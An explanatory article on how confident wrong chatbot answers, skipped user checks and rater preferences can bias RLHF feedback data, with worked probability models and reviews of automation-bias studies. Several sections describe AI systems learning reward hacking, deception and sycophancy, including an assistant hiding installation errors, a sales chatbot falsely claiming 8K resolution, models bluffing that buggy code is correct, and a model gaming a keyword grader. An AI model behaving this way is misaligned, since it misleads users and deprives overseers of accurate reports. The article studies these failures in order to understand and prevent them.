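# Confident AI answers, user checking and bias in feedback data

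## How user ratings and rater choices become training signals

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on people's opinions of their answers. Some opinions come from paid raters, who read two or more answers to the same question and pick the better one. Others come from ordinary users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. Engineers turn the opinions into numerical scores and adjust the model until its answers score well, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method works only as well as people can tell good answers from bad ones, which for factual questions often requires looking something up.

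Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the Suez Canal opened, and it replies, "The Suez Canal opened in 1871." The correct year is 1869, but the answer sounds certain and the date is plausible, so the user clicks thumbs-up without looking it up. The company now has a wrong answer recorded as a good one. If the chatbot had replied, "1871, I think, but check the year," the user might have checked and found the mistake.

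The worry is that this happens often enough to shape later models. Spelled out, the claim has five links:

1. The answer sounds certain, whatever the model's actual chance of being right. (How certain an answer sounds is its *expressed confidence*.)
2. Because it sounds certain, the person does less *checking*: opening a source, running the code, asking elsewhere.
3. The error goes unnoticed.
4. The person rates the answer better than it deserves.
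5. Training on many such ratings makes confident errors more common in the next model.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A user may already know the date or never click anything, and a developer may give the clicks too little weight to matter. Ratings could also come to favour certainty more directly, because people may like definite answers and rate them higher even if they check them just as much. The two cases would need different remedies, though the trained model might look the same in both.

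### Paid raters and users

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes in unusual detail the raters for InstructGPT, a model whose training method OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Two contractors who judged the same pair of answers agreed about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons. The contractors usually hadn't written the questions, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. OpenAI generally told them to skip items that required expertise they lacked.

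Paid rating is expensive. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a fairly small contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly deliveries for around $500,000. But the developer can at least tell paid raters what to reward and pay them to spend time checking answers.

Users get no instructions or pay, and they click in passing. But they know what they wanted to find out, and they have a stake in the answer because they may act on it. If the answer is wrong, they may discover this only after their click is recorded. Very few users click at all. On Meta's chatbot, users put a heart on roughly one message in a thousand, and the hearts clustered in emotional conversation, recommendations and personal writing (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Thumbs data, the record of such clicks on a live service, therefore come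 from a small and self-selected part of the traffic.

The format of the task also matters. A rater who sees "1869" beside "1871" can tell that at least one of them is wrong, while the user in the example saw a single date and had no such warning. (ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers and asked them to choose, so some users also make comparisons.) But a rater who can't tell which date is right still has to pick one, and may then choose based on tone.

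Instructions to raters can also have the opposite effect. OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning candour about the limits of one's knowledge, and the resulting model hedged too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that no one could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged because the contractors rewarded hedging, but they did not test this explanation. If it is right, raters do not inevitably teach a model to sound certain, and much depends on what the developer tells them to look for.

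### From choices to scores: the RLHF pipeline

Classic RLHF has three steps. First, contractors write good answers to sample prompts, and engineers train a general text-predicting model to imitate those answers. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this step.

In the second step, the model produces several answers to each of a larger set of prompts, and raters rank them. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Engineers use these records of which answer a person preferred, called preference data, to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

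The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean that raters should be equally likely to prefer either answer. If A's score is higher by 1, raters should prefer A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P over all of them. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

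The formula has no term for truth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the score reflects whatever the rater was responding to. Preference data are not meant to record correctness either. Lambert notes that the chosen answer only has to beat the alternatives shown, and sometimes all of the answers are wrong. If raters pick a crisp but wrong "1871" over a hesitant "1869, I think" 60 times in 100, a reward model that fits their choices scores the wrong date about 0.41 higher.

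In the third step the model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the scores are only a stand-in for what people want, engineers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model's earlier behaviour. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × drift

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

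The penalty also controls how much a slight lean in the ratings can grow. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution to this problem, in which the odds of one answer over another equal their odds in the starting model multiplied by e^(lead/β). With β at 1, a lead of 0.41 multiplies the odds of "1871" by 1.5. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 58, so a 60–40 preference among raters can lead the model to give the preferred answer almost every time. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because actual training may not reach the exact solution and the scale of reward scores varies.

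Developers know that raters' habits affect reward models, and a preference for length is a familiar example. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes the system behind a Chinese chatbot, which used 221,866 comparisons. It reports that people tend to prefer longer, well-structured answers, which can lead a reward model to overrate length. To correct for this, the team grouped the pairs by difference in length and, within each group, balanced the cases in which the longer answer won against those in which it lost. A computer can measure length directly, but to correct for expressed confidence in the same way, a developer would first need a reliable measure of how certain an answer sounds, and would then have to avoid penalising answers that are certain and right.

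### Training on single clicks

Users usually give a thumbs-up to a single answer without comparing it with another, so the pairwise formula does not directly apply. One solution is to train a model to predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022) describes an early version, a classifier that learned from chatbot users' signals of whether they were satisfied and could pick the most promising of several candidate replies.

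Han and colleagues used the idea at Meta on a much larger scale. They collected a million examples from live conversations, labelled each 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not, and raised the share of hearts to 10% so that a model would have enough of them to learn from. The model estimated the chance that an answer would get a heart. They then added this estimate, at a modest weight, to two reward models built on annotators' judgments of helpfulness and safety.

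In live tests, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the baseline. It also scored 16% lower on the helpfulness reward model and produced too many goodbyes. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, and their share of the model's output rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. This is reward hacking, in which the training score goes up without any improvement in the intended task.

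In the Meta work, the messages that tended to attract hearts included factual answers that users perceived as correct, which can include confident errors like the Suez answer. The model that predicted clicks was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so the team treated it as useful only for tone and style. A developer who used the same score to measure overall quality would have had no protection against rewarding confident errors.

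The other way is to skip the click-predicting model and train the chatbot on good and bad examples directly. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), the method of Ethayarajh and colleagues, needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer. Let s be the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began, z a reference level based on the model's overall drift, and σ the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

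for a desirable answer: λ × (1 − σ(β(s − z)))
for an undesirable answer: λ × (1 − σ(β(z − s)))

Training rewards the model for making approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely, relative to how far it has drifted overall. Developers can correct for imbalanced data by giving the two kinds of answer different weights λ. With one good example for every ten bad ones, the KTO paper recommends weighting the good ones ten to fifteen times as heavily. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) used KTO to study training on thumbs data, treating the best-scoring sixteenth of simulated conversations as thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs-down.

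Labeling single answers instead of comparing pairs loses surprisingly little information. When Han and colleagues split up a public set of preference pairs so that each prompt kept only one answer, a reward model trained on the remaining data was 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer. Ratings from real users are harder to interpret, because a thumbs-up at the end of a long conversation may concern something said much earlier.

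KTO has some resistance to mislabelled examples, since those that clash strongly with what the model has already learned have little effect on it. This helps against stray clicks, but much less against an error that most users share. When feedback on an answer conflicts, KTO at its default settings moves the model towards the majority's choice, so the many users who did not look up the canal could outweigh the few who did.

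### How much human ratings still decide

Human choices were central to training in 2022 but are now one of several training signals. In the November 2026 version of the book, Lambert traces this change through published training recipes. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, was trained on about a million preference pairs, with a short final stage on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could verify. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was first trained at length on checkable problems, and preference-based reward models were added near the end. Several 2026 systems use separate specialist models trained for different fields, whose skills are then merged into one model.

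Checkable rewards give no credit for a confident tone, because a program scores the answer by comparing it with the known result or running the code. Most everyday questions cannot be checked this way, and developers increasingly use AI judges for them. Some judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. Others, like the generative reward models trained on *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human judgments, write a critique of the answer before scoring it. Companies also publish specifications of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, but outsiders cannot see exactly how these documents become instructions for raters.

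No public figure exists for the share of human ratings in the training of today's leading models, and Lambert calls the balance between human and AI preference data unknown. Human ratings probably matter least in mathematics and programming and more in advice, explanation and conversation. Lambert also describes preference training as largely a matter of style, and how certain an answer sounds is part of its style. The influence of human raters may therefore have shrunk most in areas where their factual mistakes were easy to catch anyway. AI judges do not entirely remove the problem, because a judge trained on human choices can inherit the raters' biases.

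### Confident errors and sycophancy

Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy, can distort ratings in much the same way as a confident error and is easily confused with one. A sycophantic answer depends on the user's views. Suppose a canal opened in 1869. A chatbot that tells everyone "The canal opened in 1871" is making a confident error. If it gives 1869 to most people but switches to 1871 for a user who mentions having always believed that date, it is being sycophantic, even if the reply is full of "perhaps" and "I think". Researchers can separate the two by changing the user's stated opinion while holding the question fixed, or by changing the tone while holding the facts fixed.

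Sycophancy and confident errors also call for different remedies. Lambert reports an open question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Using a separate rater removes the pleasure of being agreed with, but doesn't help if the rater cannot tell whether a date should be 1869 or 1871. Errors may even be more likely to go unnoticed if the prompt writer knew the subject and the rater does not. The best-known failure of training on user feedback, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, was a case of sycophancy, so it is at best indirect evidence about confident errors.

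### Which evidence can test which link

No single kind of study covers every step from a confident answer to biased feedback data. Experiments that show people the same wrong answer in a confident and a hesitant version can measure whether the tone makes people check less and whether they then miss the error. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, addresses the same two steps. Participants in such experiments don't necessarily rate the answers, and when they do, their ratings are seldom used for training.

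Experiments on raters measure how often people approve answers that the researchers know to be wrong. Audits of reward models can show whether the scores favor answers that sound certain, but not whether that preference arose because raters missed errors or because they simply liked definite answers. Records from live services show how often real users check and click, but they rarely show which answers were wrong, and they miss any checking done in another browser tab.

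Evidence on the last step, how ratings change a model, comes mainly from company reports and training experiments. The reports cover models that millions of people use, but companies tend to change several things at once. A training experiment can change the feedback alone, but usually relies on smaller models or simulated raters. A probability model can be used to calculate how many errors would have to go unnoticed before ratings favoured the wrong answer, though it adds no observations. Trials of remedies come closest to a causal test of the middle step, from missing checks to high ratings. If getting people to check more lowers their ratings of confident errors, then missing checks were part of the reason for the high ratings.

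## A probability model of ratings when errors go unnoticed

A few probabilities are enough to model how an error in an answer affects its rating. The numbers in the worked examples are invented, not estimates of real user behavior.

### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

The model needs five quantities:

- w, the share of answers that are wrong
- c, the chance that a user checks a wrong answer, which may depend on how certain it sounds
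- d, the chance that a check finds the error
- n, the chance that a user who has found an error clicks thumbs-down
- u, the chance that any other user clicks thumbs-up

Users find an error in a share f = w × c × d of all answers. They click thumbs-down on f × n of all answers and thumbs-up on (1 − f) × u, so the positivity rate, meaning thumbs-ups as a share of all thumbs clicks, is

positivity rate = (1 − f) × u / [(1 − f) × u + f × n]

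In this model, users who miss an error behave the same as users who received a correct answer. It leaves out users who click thumbs-down for other reasons, such as a dull reply, and users who wrongly reject a correct answer.

In this model, there are 1,000 hedged answers and 1,000 confident ones, and 20% of each group are wrong. Users check 50% of the wrong hedged answers but only 20% of the wrong confident ones. A check finds the error 80% of the time. Of the users who find an error, 10% click thumbs-down, and 3% of all other users click thumbs-up. The last column of the table shows a confident style that is wrong half the time. The click counts are averages, so some are fractions.

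| | Hedged, 20% wrong | Confident, 20% wrong | Confident, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 200 | 500 |
| Wrong answers that users check | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Errors found | 80 | 32 | 80 |
| Thumbs-down clicks | 8 | 3.2 | 8 |
| Thumbs-up clicks | 27.6 | 29.0 | 27.6 |
| Positivity rate | 78% | 90% | 78% |

The two styles are equally accurate, but the confident one has a positivity rate 12 points higher. The positivity rate depends on the error rate and the checking rate only through their product. Users check confident errors 40% as often as hedged ones, so the confident style could make two and a half times as many errors, making it wrong 50% of the time, and still match the hedged style's positivity rate. In the last column, nearly half of the thumbs-ups go to wrong answers.

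Among wrong answers, hedged ones receive 8 thumbs-downs and 3.6 thumbs-ups, while confident ones receive 3.2 thumbs-downs and 5 thumbs-ups. Most people who rate a confident wrong answer therefore approve of it. At these clicking rates, users would have to check at least 29% of wrong answers before thumbs-downs outnumbered thumbs-ups. This matters for methods like KTO that tend to follow the majority.

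The size of the bias also depends on how the developer uses the clicks. A model that only predicts thumbs-ups, like the one Meta built from hearts, would learn thumbs-up rates of 2.9% for confident answers and 2.8% for hedged ones. Nearly all of the gap in positivity comes from missing thumbs-downs, so a developer who ignores thumbs-downs would pick up much less of this bias, but would also learn very little about errors.

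### Paired comparisons

Now give a rater two answers to the same question, a confident wrong one ("1871") and a hedged right one ("1869, I think"). A rater who finds the error never picks the wrong answer. Let t be the chance that a rater who has not found it does. Then

P(wrong answer wins) = t × (1 − c × d)

Suppose t is 0.7 and a check again finds the error 80% of the time. If 30% of raters check, the wrong answer wins 0.7 × 0.76, or about 53% of comparisons. If 40% check, it wins about 48%. It wins exactly half when about 36% check.

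A 53% win rate gives the wrong answer a reward lead of 0.13. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, fully optimised training would then multiply the wrong answer's odds by 3.6. With 40% checking, training would instead reduce those odds to 0.38 times their starting value.

If raters who hadn't found the error split evenly, t would be 0.5, and the wrong answer could never win more than half of its paired comparisons, however little anyone checked. For it to win more than half, some of these raters must lean towards the confident answer, either because they like it or because they take its tone as a sign that it is right. With single clicks, skipped checks are enough without this lean.

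Raters will also compare confident right answers with hedged wrong ones. With 30% checking and the same preference for confidence, the right answer wins 77% of the time. A reward model that adds separate scores for tone and correctness can fit both results by giving 0.55 points for being right and more, 0.67, for sounding confident.

Whether training then produces more confident errors depends on what else the model could have answered. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a theorem that holds for any trait of an answer, and apply it to agreement with users' false beliefs. Under the exact solution to the RLHF problem, a trait becomes more common if it has a positive covariance with e^(score/β) among the starting model's answers to a prompt. When the training pressure is weak, this means the trait becomes more common if answers that have it score higher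 on average than answers that don't.

Suppose the starting model gets a question right 80% of the time and sounds confident half the time, whether or not it is right. Confident errors score 0.67 and its other answers average 0.78, so training makes confident errors rarer, mainly because confident right answers score highest. But on a question the model never gets right, the only alternatives are hedged errors, which score 0, so training makes confident errors more common. On these numbers, most of the damage is on questions beyond the model's knowledge, where a hedge would have helped the reader most.

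### Why more ratings do not remove the bias

With 1,000 answers in each style, the developer in the first example has about 68 clicks in total. The gap in positivity has a margin of error of roughly 17 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With a million answers in each style, the margin shrinks to about half a point. The developer can then be almost certain that users rate the confident style more highly, even though it is no more accurate than the other.

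Statisticians know this problem from recommender systems, which predict how people would rate songs or films they haven't rated. Marlin and Zemel (2009) explain in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* that most such systems assume ratings are *missing at random*, which means that the chance that a rating is missing does not depend on what it or any other missing rating would have been. If people tend to keep quiet about things they dislike, the assumption fails, and both the recorded ratings and the predictions are too high.

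Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, tested the assumption with 2006 data from Yahoo's internet radio service. They asked listeners to rate ten songs picked at random and compared the results with ratings the same people had chosen to give. They estimated that listeners had rated 22.5% of the songs they would give five stars and only 1.4% of those they would give one star. Listeners could steer the station towards music they liked, which accounts for some of the difference. When the researchers built these rates into their prediction model, its average error on random songs fell from 1.21 stars to 0.71. Making the model more complex without accounting for the missing ratings slightly increased the error, because the model fitted the skewed ratings more closely.

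The improvement relied on rates that the researchers had estimated from outside data, namely 400 other listeners' ratings of randomly chosen songs. When they let the model adjust the rates itself, the improvement was much smaller. To get similar data, a chatbot developer could have experts check a random sample of answers, regardless of what users clicked.

The same idea applies to chatbot ratings if we consider the rating each user would give after learning the truth. In the first worked example, that informed rating reaches the developer for 3% of right answers, 4% of wrong hedged answers and 1.6% of wrong confident ones. Chatbot users can also easily be mistaken about whether an answer is right, whereas listeners are seldom mistaken about whether they like a song. In the example, a further 2.5% of wrong confident answers get a thumbs-up from someone who would not have given it if they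 had noticed the error.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) shows how far statistics can correct chatbot feedback data. For each topic, a developer can count the clicks and the thumbs-ups among them. From those two counts, the developer has to estimate three unknowns: the share of good answers, and the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users click. Many combinations fit the counts equally well. In the paper's simulation, 62.5% of answers were good, but the estimate from raw clicks was 26% because dissatisfied users clicked more often. A model that assumed satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to click within a topic produced narrow 95% intervals, none of which contained the true figure in 50 repeated simulations. A model given rough outside knowledge of the two clicking rates produced intervals about 40 percentage points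 wide, and all 50 contained the true figure.

However, their simulated users always click the correct button, so the method corrects for users who don't click but not for unnoticed errors. Unnoticed errors add a fourth unknown, the chance of noticing, which cannot be estimated from the click counts. Passive signals such as copying an answer have similar gaps. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may copy nothing, and that some answers are more likely than others to prompt any action.

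Not every kind of rating error is this stubborn. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automated graders that make mistakes. If a grader's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is right, then

average reward = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × accuracy

where FP is the share of wrong answers it accepts and FN the share of right answers it rejects. Such mistakes weaken the advantage of right answers but usually don't reverse it, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study they cite, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test only from about 76% to 72%.

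In the thumbs example, users let 60% of wrong hedged answers and 84% of wrong confident answers pass. When all the answers being compared have the same tone, FP is the same for each and cancels out, and right answers still get higher ratings. When the tones differ, FP does not cancel out, and switching from a hedged to a confident tone raises acceptance of a wrong answer by 24 percentage points but does not raise acceptance of a right one.

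In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a grader's errors depend on a feature of the answer. They trained small models on arithmetic with a grader that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it, and their accuracy levelled off below that of models trained with an accurate grader. When it was "python", one model began writing imitation code with an arbitrary number as its output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates erroneous rewards, but it does not examine which errors lead to which outcomes. Expressed confidence is more like "Certainly" than like a random error, since a model can easily produce it on any question. But human raters respond to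 confidence less mechanically than a program responds to a keyword, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect of tone would be.

### When raters see only part of the picture

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove more general results about RLHF under *partial observability*, where raters see only part of what matters. Each course of events has a true value, G. The rater uses observations to form a belief about what happened, then judges by the expected value under that belief, G_obs. The rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with G_obs in place of G. For the canal question, the rater observes the answer's text but not the real opening date.

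Even with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF then favours the behaviour with the highest average G_obs, whatever its average G. To describe how this can go wrong, Lang and colleagues define two kinds of error:

overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)
underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

Two definitions compare a trained model with a reference model, here the one that would be best by true value. The trained model shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation and average G_obs are both higher, so it looks better partly because raters overestimate it more. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation is lower but its average G is also lower, so it gives up real value to make its good work visible. Neither definition requires intent to deceive.

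The main theorem compares a model that is best by G_obs but not by G with one that is best by G but not by G_obs. Relative to the second model, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For any model, average G_obs minus average G equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The first model has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G, so this difference is larger for it, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

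Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an AI assistant that installs software while the user reads a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. A log without errors could mean that the assistant never attempted the installation, or that the installation failed and the assistant hid the errors. If the user rarely suspects that errors are being hidden, RLHF teaches the assistant to hide them. In a small computational experiment, the assistant stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

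In their example of overjustification, the user is instead too sceptical. A successful installation produces no message by default, and the user takes the silence to mean that a step was skipped. The assistant therefore learns to print a long log that the user would rather not read. A chatbot could similarly pad a correct answer with an unnecessary derivation, so making raters more suspicious would not completely solve the problem.

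The theorem fits skipped checks imperfectly because it requires that the same events always look the same to the rater. In the worked examples, a rater may or may not check, so they may notice an error in one answer and miss it in an identical one. Lang and colleagues also treat the rater's view as given and do not model how hard the rater chooses to look. The problem disappears if the rater knows exactly how the model behaves and reasons perfectly about it, because G_obs and G then have the same average. For example, a rater who knew that half of a model's confident dates were wrong would not be impressed by its tone. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it suggests that experience with a model's mistakes can reduce the bias.

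Lang and colleagues show that a developer can't always correct for what raters don't see. Even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs, the rater's choices may leave the true values ambiguous. If two outcomes always look the same to the rater, the choices reveal only their average value, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Without this ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about values. A version of RLHF that accounted for the rater's limited view found the best behaviour in three of four test cases where standard RLHF chose badly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends the approach by describing a rater's beliefs in terms of the features the rater thinks are present, but this still leaves some ambiguity in general.

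### Where the argument weakens

The first worked example gave both styles the same error rate. If expressed confidence tracks accuracy, however, checking confident answers less is a sensible way to save time. Suppose 5% of confident answers and 40% of hedged answers are wrong. With the same checking and clicking rates as before, positivity is about 97% for the confident style and 61% for the hedged one, so the more accurate style gets better ratings. But the confident style would keep getting better ratings until it was wrong two and a half times as often as the hedged one. Training could therefore weaken the link between expressed confidence and accuracy long before positivity showed a problem.

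The bias also shrinks if users discover errors before they rate, as when code crashes or a restaurant turns out to be closed. If both styles are wrong 20% of the time and users discover half of the errors they would otherwise have missed, positivity becomes 70% for the confident style and 65% for the hedged one, a gap of 5 points instead of 12.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of later feedback in training. Its chatbots advised simulated customers who could not see the product details. When the customers rated the advice immediately, training raised their satisfaction but lowered the real value of their purchases. One chatbot learned to claim that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the raters first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, satisfaction and real value both rose. A language model played the customers and raters in training, so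 the result shows what immediate ratings can do to a model, but not how often human customers would be fooled. For many factual questions, users never see an outcome that would reveal an error, so someone who repeats the wrong canal date at dinner may never learn that it was wrong.

Other reward signals can also outweigh the ratings. In the paired example with 30% checking, the confident error led by only 0.13, so a separate accuracy score that deducted more than that would reverse the order. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a similar balance with automated rewards in *Honesty Is a Race*. They asked models whether a program was correct. The answer "correct" always earned a reward b, because the grader did not verify it, while "buggy" earned r only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. If the model finds such an input with probability p, reporting the bug earns more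 on average when p × r > b. In tests on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run above this threshold ended with the model mostly bluffing, while runs well below it did. At three times the threshold, however, two code models called about half of all correct programs buggy. Penalising confident errors too heavily could likewise lead to needless hedging, which InstructGPT already showed.

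### Less checking or a liking for confident prose

A liking for confident prose could produce the same ratings. If users in the first example checked 50% of the wrong confident answers, as they do the hedged ones, they would find 80 errors in 1,000 confident answers instead of 32. If only 4% of the users who find an error click thumbs-down, because the answer was pleasant to read, and 3.2% of everyone else click thumbs-up, the developer again receives 3.2 thumbs-downs and 29 thumbs-ups. Both the positivity of 90% and the number of clicks are the same as before.

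Paired comparisons have the same ambiguity. The confident error wins 53% of the time if 30% of raters check and those who don't pick it with probability 0.7. It also wins 53% of the time if half of them check and those who don't pick it with probability 0.89. Lang and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, one cannot infer both how people choose and what they value from their choices alone. Experimenters have found that raters prefer assertive answers, so the second case is a serious possibility.

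Extra information can separate the two explanations. One source is a record of how often people check answers. Another is a comparison between two correct answers that differ only in tone. Neither answer contains an error that a skipped check could hide, so a rater with no other bias should be indifferent between them. If raters prefer the confident version, they either like the style or treat it as evidence of accuracy. Raters who already know the answer don't need that evidence, so any preference they still show is probably a matter of taste.

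A trial that gets users to check confident errors as often as hedged ones would also distinguish the two explanations. If skipped checks are the whole cause, the share of positive ratings for confident answers falls from 90% to 78%, and their advantage disappears. If a taste for confident answers is the whole cause, users already check both kinds of error equally, so the advantage remains, and a developer would have to change the rating instructions or adjust the reward model for tone to remove it.

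## Experiments on whether confident answers reduce checking

In the first worked example, users were assumed to check half of the wrong answers that sound hesitant and a fifth of those that sound certain. Few experiments have measured this difference by varying how certain an answer sounds and recording whether people check it. Most experiments that vary certainty instead record *reliance*, meaning whether people adopt the AI's answer as their own.

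Whether people rely on an answer doesn't always show whether they checked it. A person may open three websites and still accept a wrong date, or may reject a correct date without checking because the chatbot wrote "I think". Many experiments also vary something other than expressed confidence, such as friendliness or whether people see an AI answer at all.

### Automation bias before chatbots

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. The students without the aid did better. Those with it made *errors of omission*, missing problems the aid had not pointed out, and *errors of commission*, following its wrong recommendations even though reliable instruments contradicted them.

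Chatbot users can make errors of commission, such as accepting a chatbot's wrong answer that the Suez Canal opened in 1871, and errors of omission, such as not learning about a medicine's dangerous side effect because the chatbot left it out. The chatbot experiments below concern errors of commission, which are easier to count.

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research and traced automation bias and the related problem of complacency to attention. As people come to trust an aid, they look less closely at the information behind it, especially when they have other tasks to do. They can therefore follow bad advice because they never looked at the evidence against it, or because they looked without taking it in. From a record of mouse clicks, researchers could detect only the first case.

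The effect can be large among trained professionals such as radiologists. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest experimental estimate comes from a mammography experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

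Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers. These differences include both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate how much wrong suggestions lowered accuracy compared with reading alone.

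A smaller 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, provides the missing comparison. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the markings, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The experiment had too few readers in each group to establish that experts are unaffected, and the mammography results suggest that they are affected too.

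In both experiments, the evidence against the AI was already on the screen, so readers could check the advice by looking carefully, without opening a source. Their ratings don't show whether they looked less carefully or saw the contradiction and deferred anyway. The researchers varied whether the advice was right, but not its tone. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that language models could worsen automation bias, because fluent and assured prose can convey more confidence than the output deserves, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

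### Hedged answers and searching

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *I'm Not Sure, But…*) varied expressed confidence in an early large experiment on how people respond to a language model's hedges. The 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong.

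One of these three groups saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, the researchers added hedges to a random half of the answers. One group's hedges were in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") and the other's were impersonal ("It's not clear, but…"). Because the hedges were placed at random, they were unrelated to whether an answer was right.

The table gives the results as percentages of answers, estimated with the researchers' statistical models.

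| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 58.4 | 80.9 | 74.8 | 77.6 |
| Correct when the AI was right | 77.9 | 88.5 | 90.2 | 88.7 |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 64.7 | 33.0 | 47.8 | 40.1 |
| Reported doing their own internet search | 92.9 | 19.1 | 27.0 | 23.2 |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI and raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Both differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these could have been due to chance.

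The evidence that hedges increased checking is weaker. The researchers recorded clicks on the links in each answer and asked people what they had based their own answers on. Neither measure differed significantly between the three groups with AI. But participants in the group that saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged ones. They clicked on links slightly less often when the answer was hedged (9.9% against 14.3%), though this difference was not statistically significant.

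People can also overstate how much they check. In the raw data from the groups with AI, participants clicked on a link for about a third of the questions but reported relying on their own reading of the linked sources for about two thirds. Some may have counted reading the titles of the links. One participant assumed that the AI was right whenever a title gave the same answer.

Hedges can also change people's answers without any checking, because someone who distrusts the AI can give the opposite answer to a yes-or-no question. If half of the AI's answers are right, indiscriminate distrust loses about as many correct answers as it gains, whereas successful checking loses none. The impersonal hedges look more like distrust. They raised users' accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% where the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% where the AI was right. With first-person hedges, the gain was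 about 8 points and the loss about 3. Kim and colleagues' breakdown was exploratory and had wide margins of error, so the contrast between the two kinds of hedge is tentative, but some people evidently reject correct answers because of a hedge.

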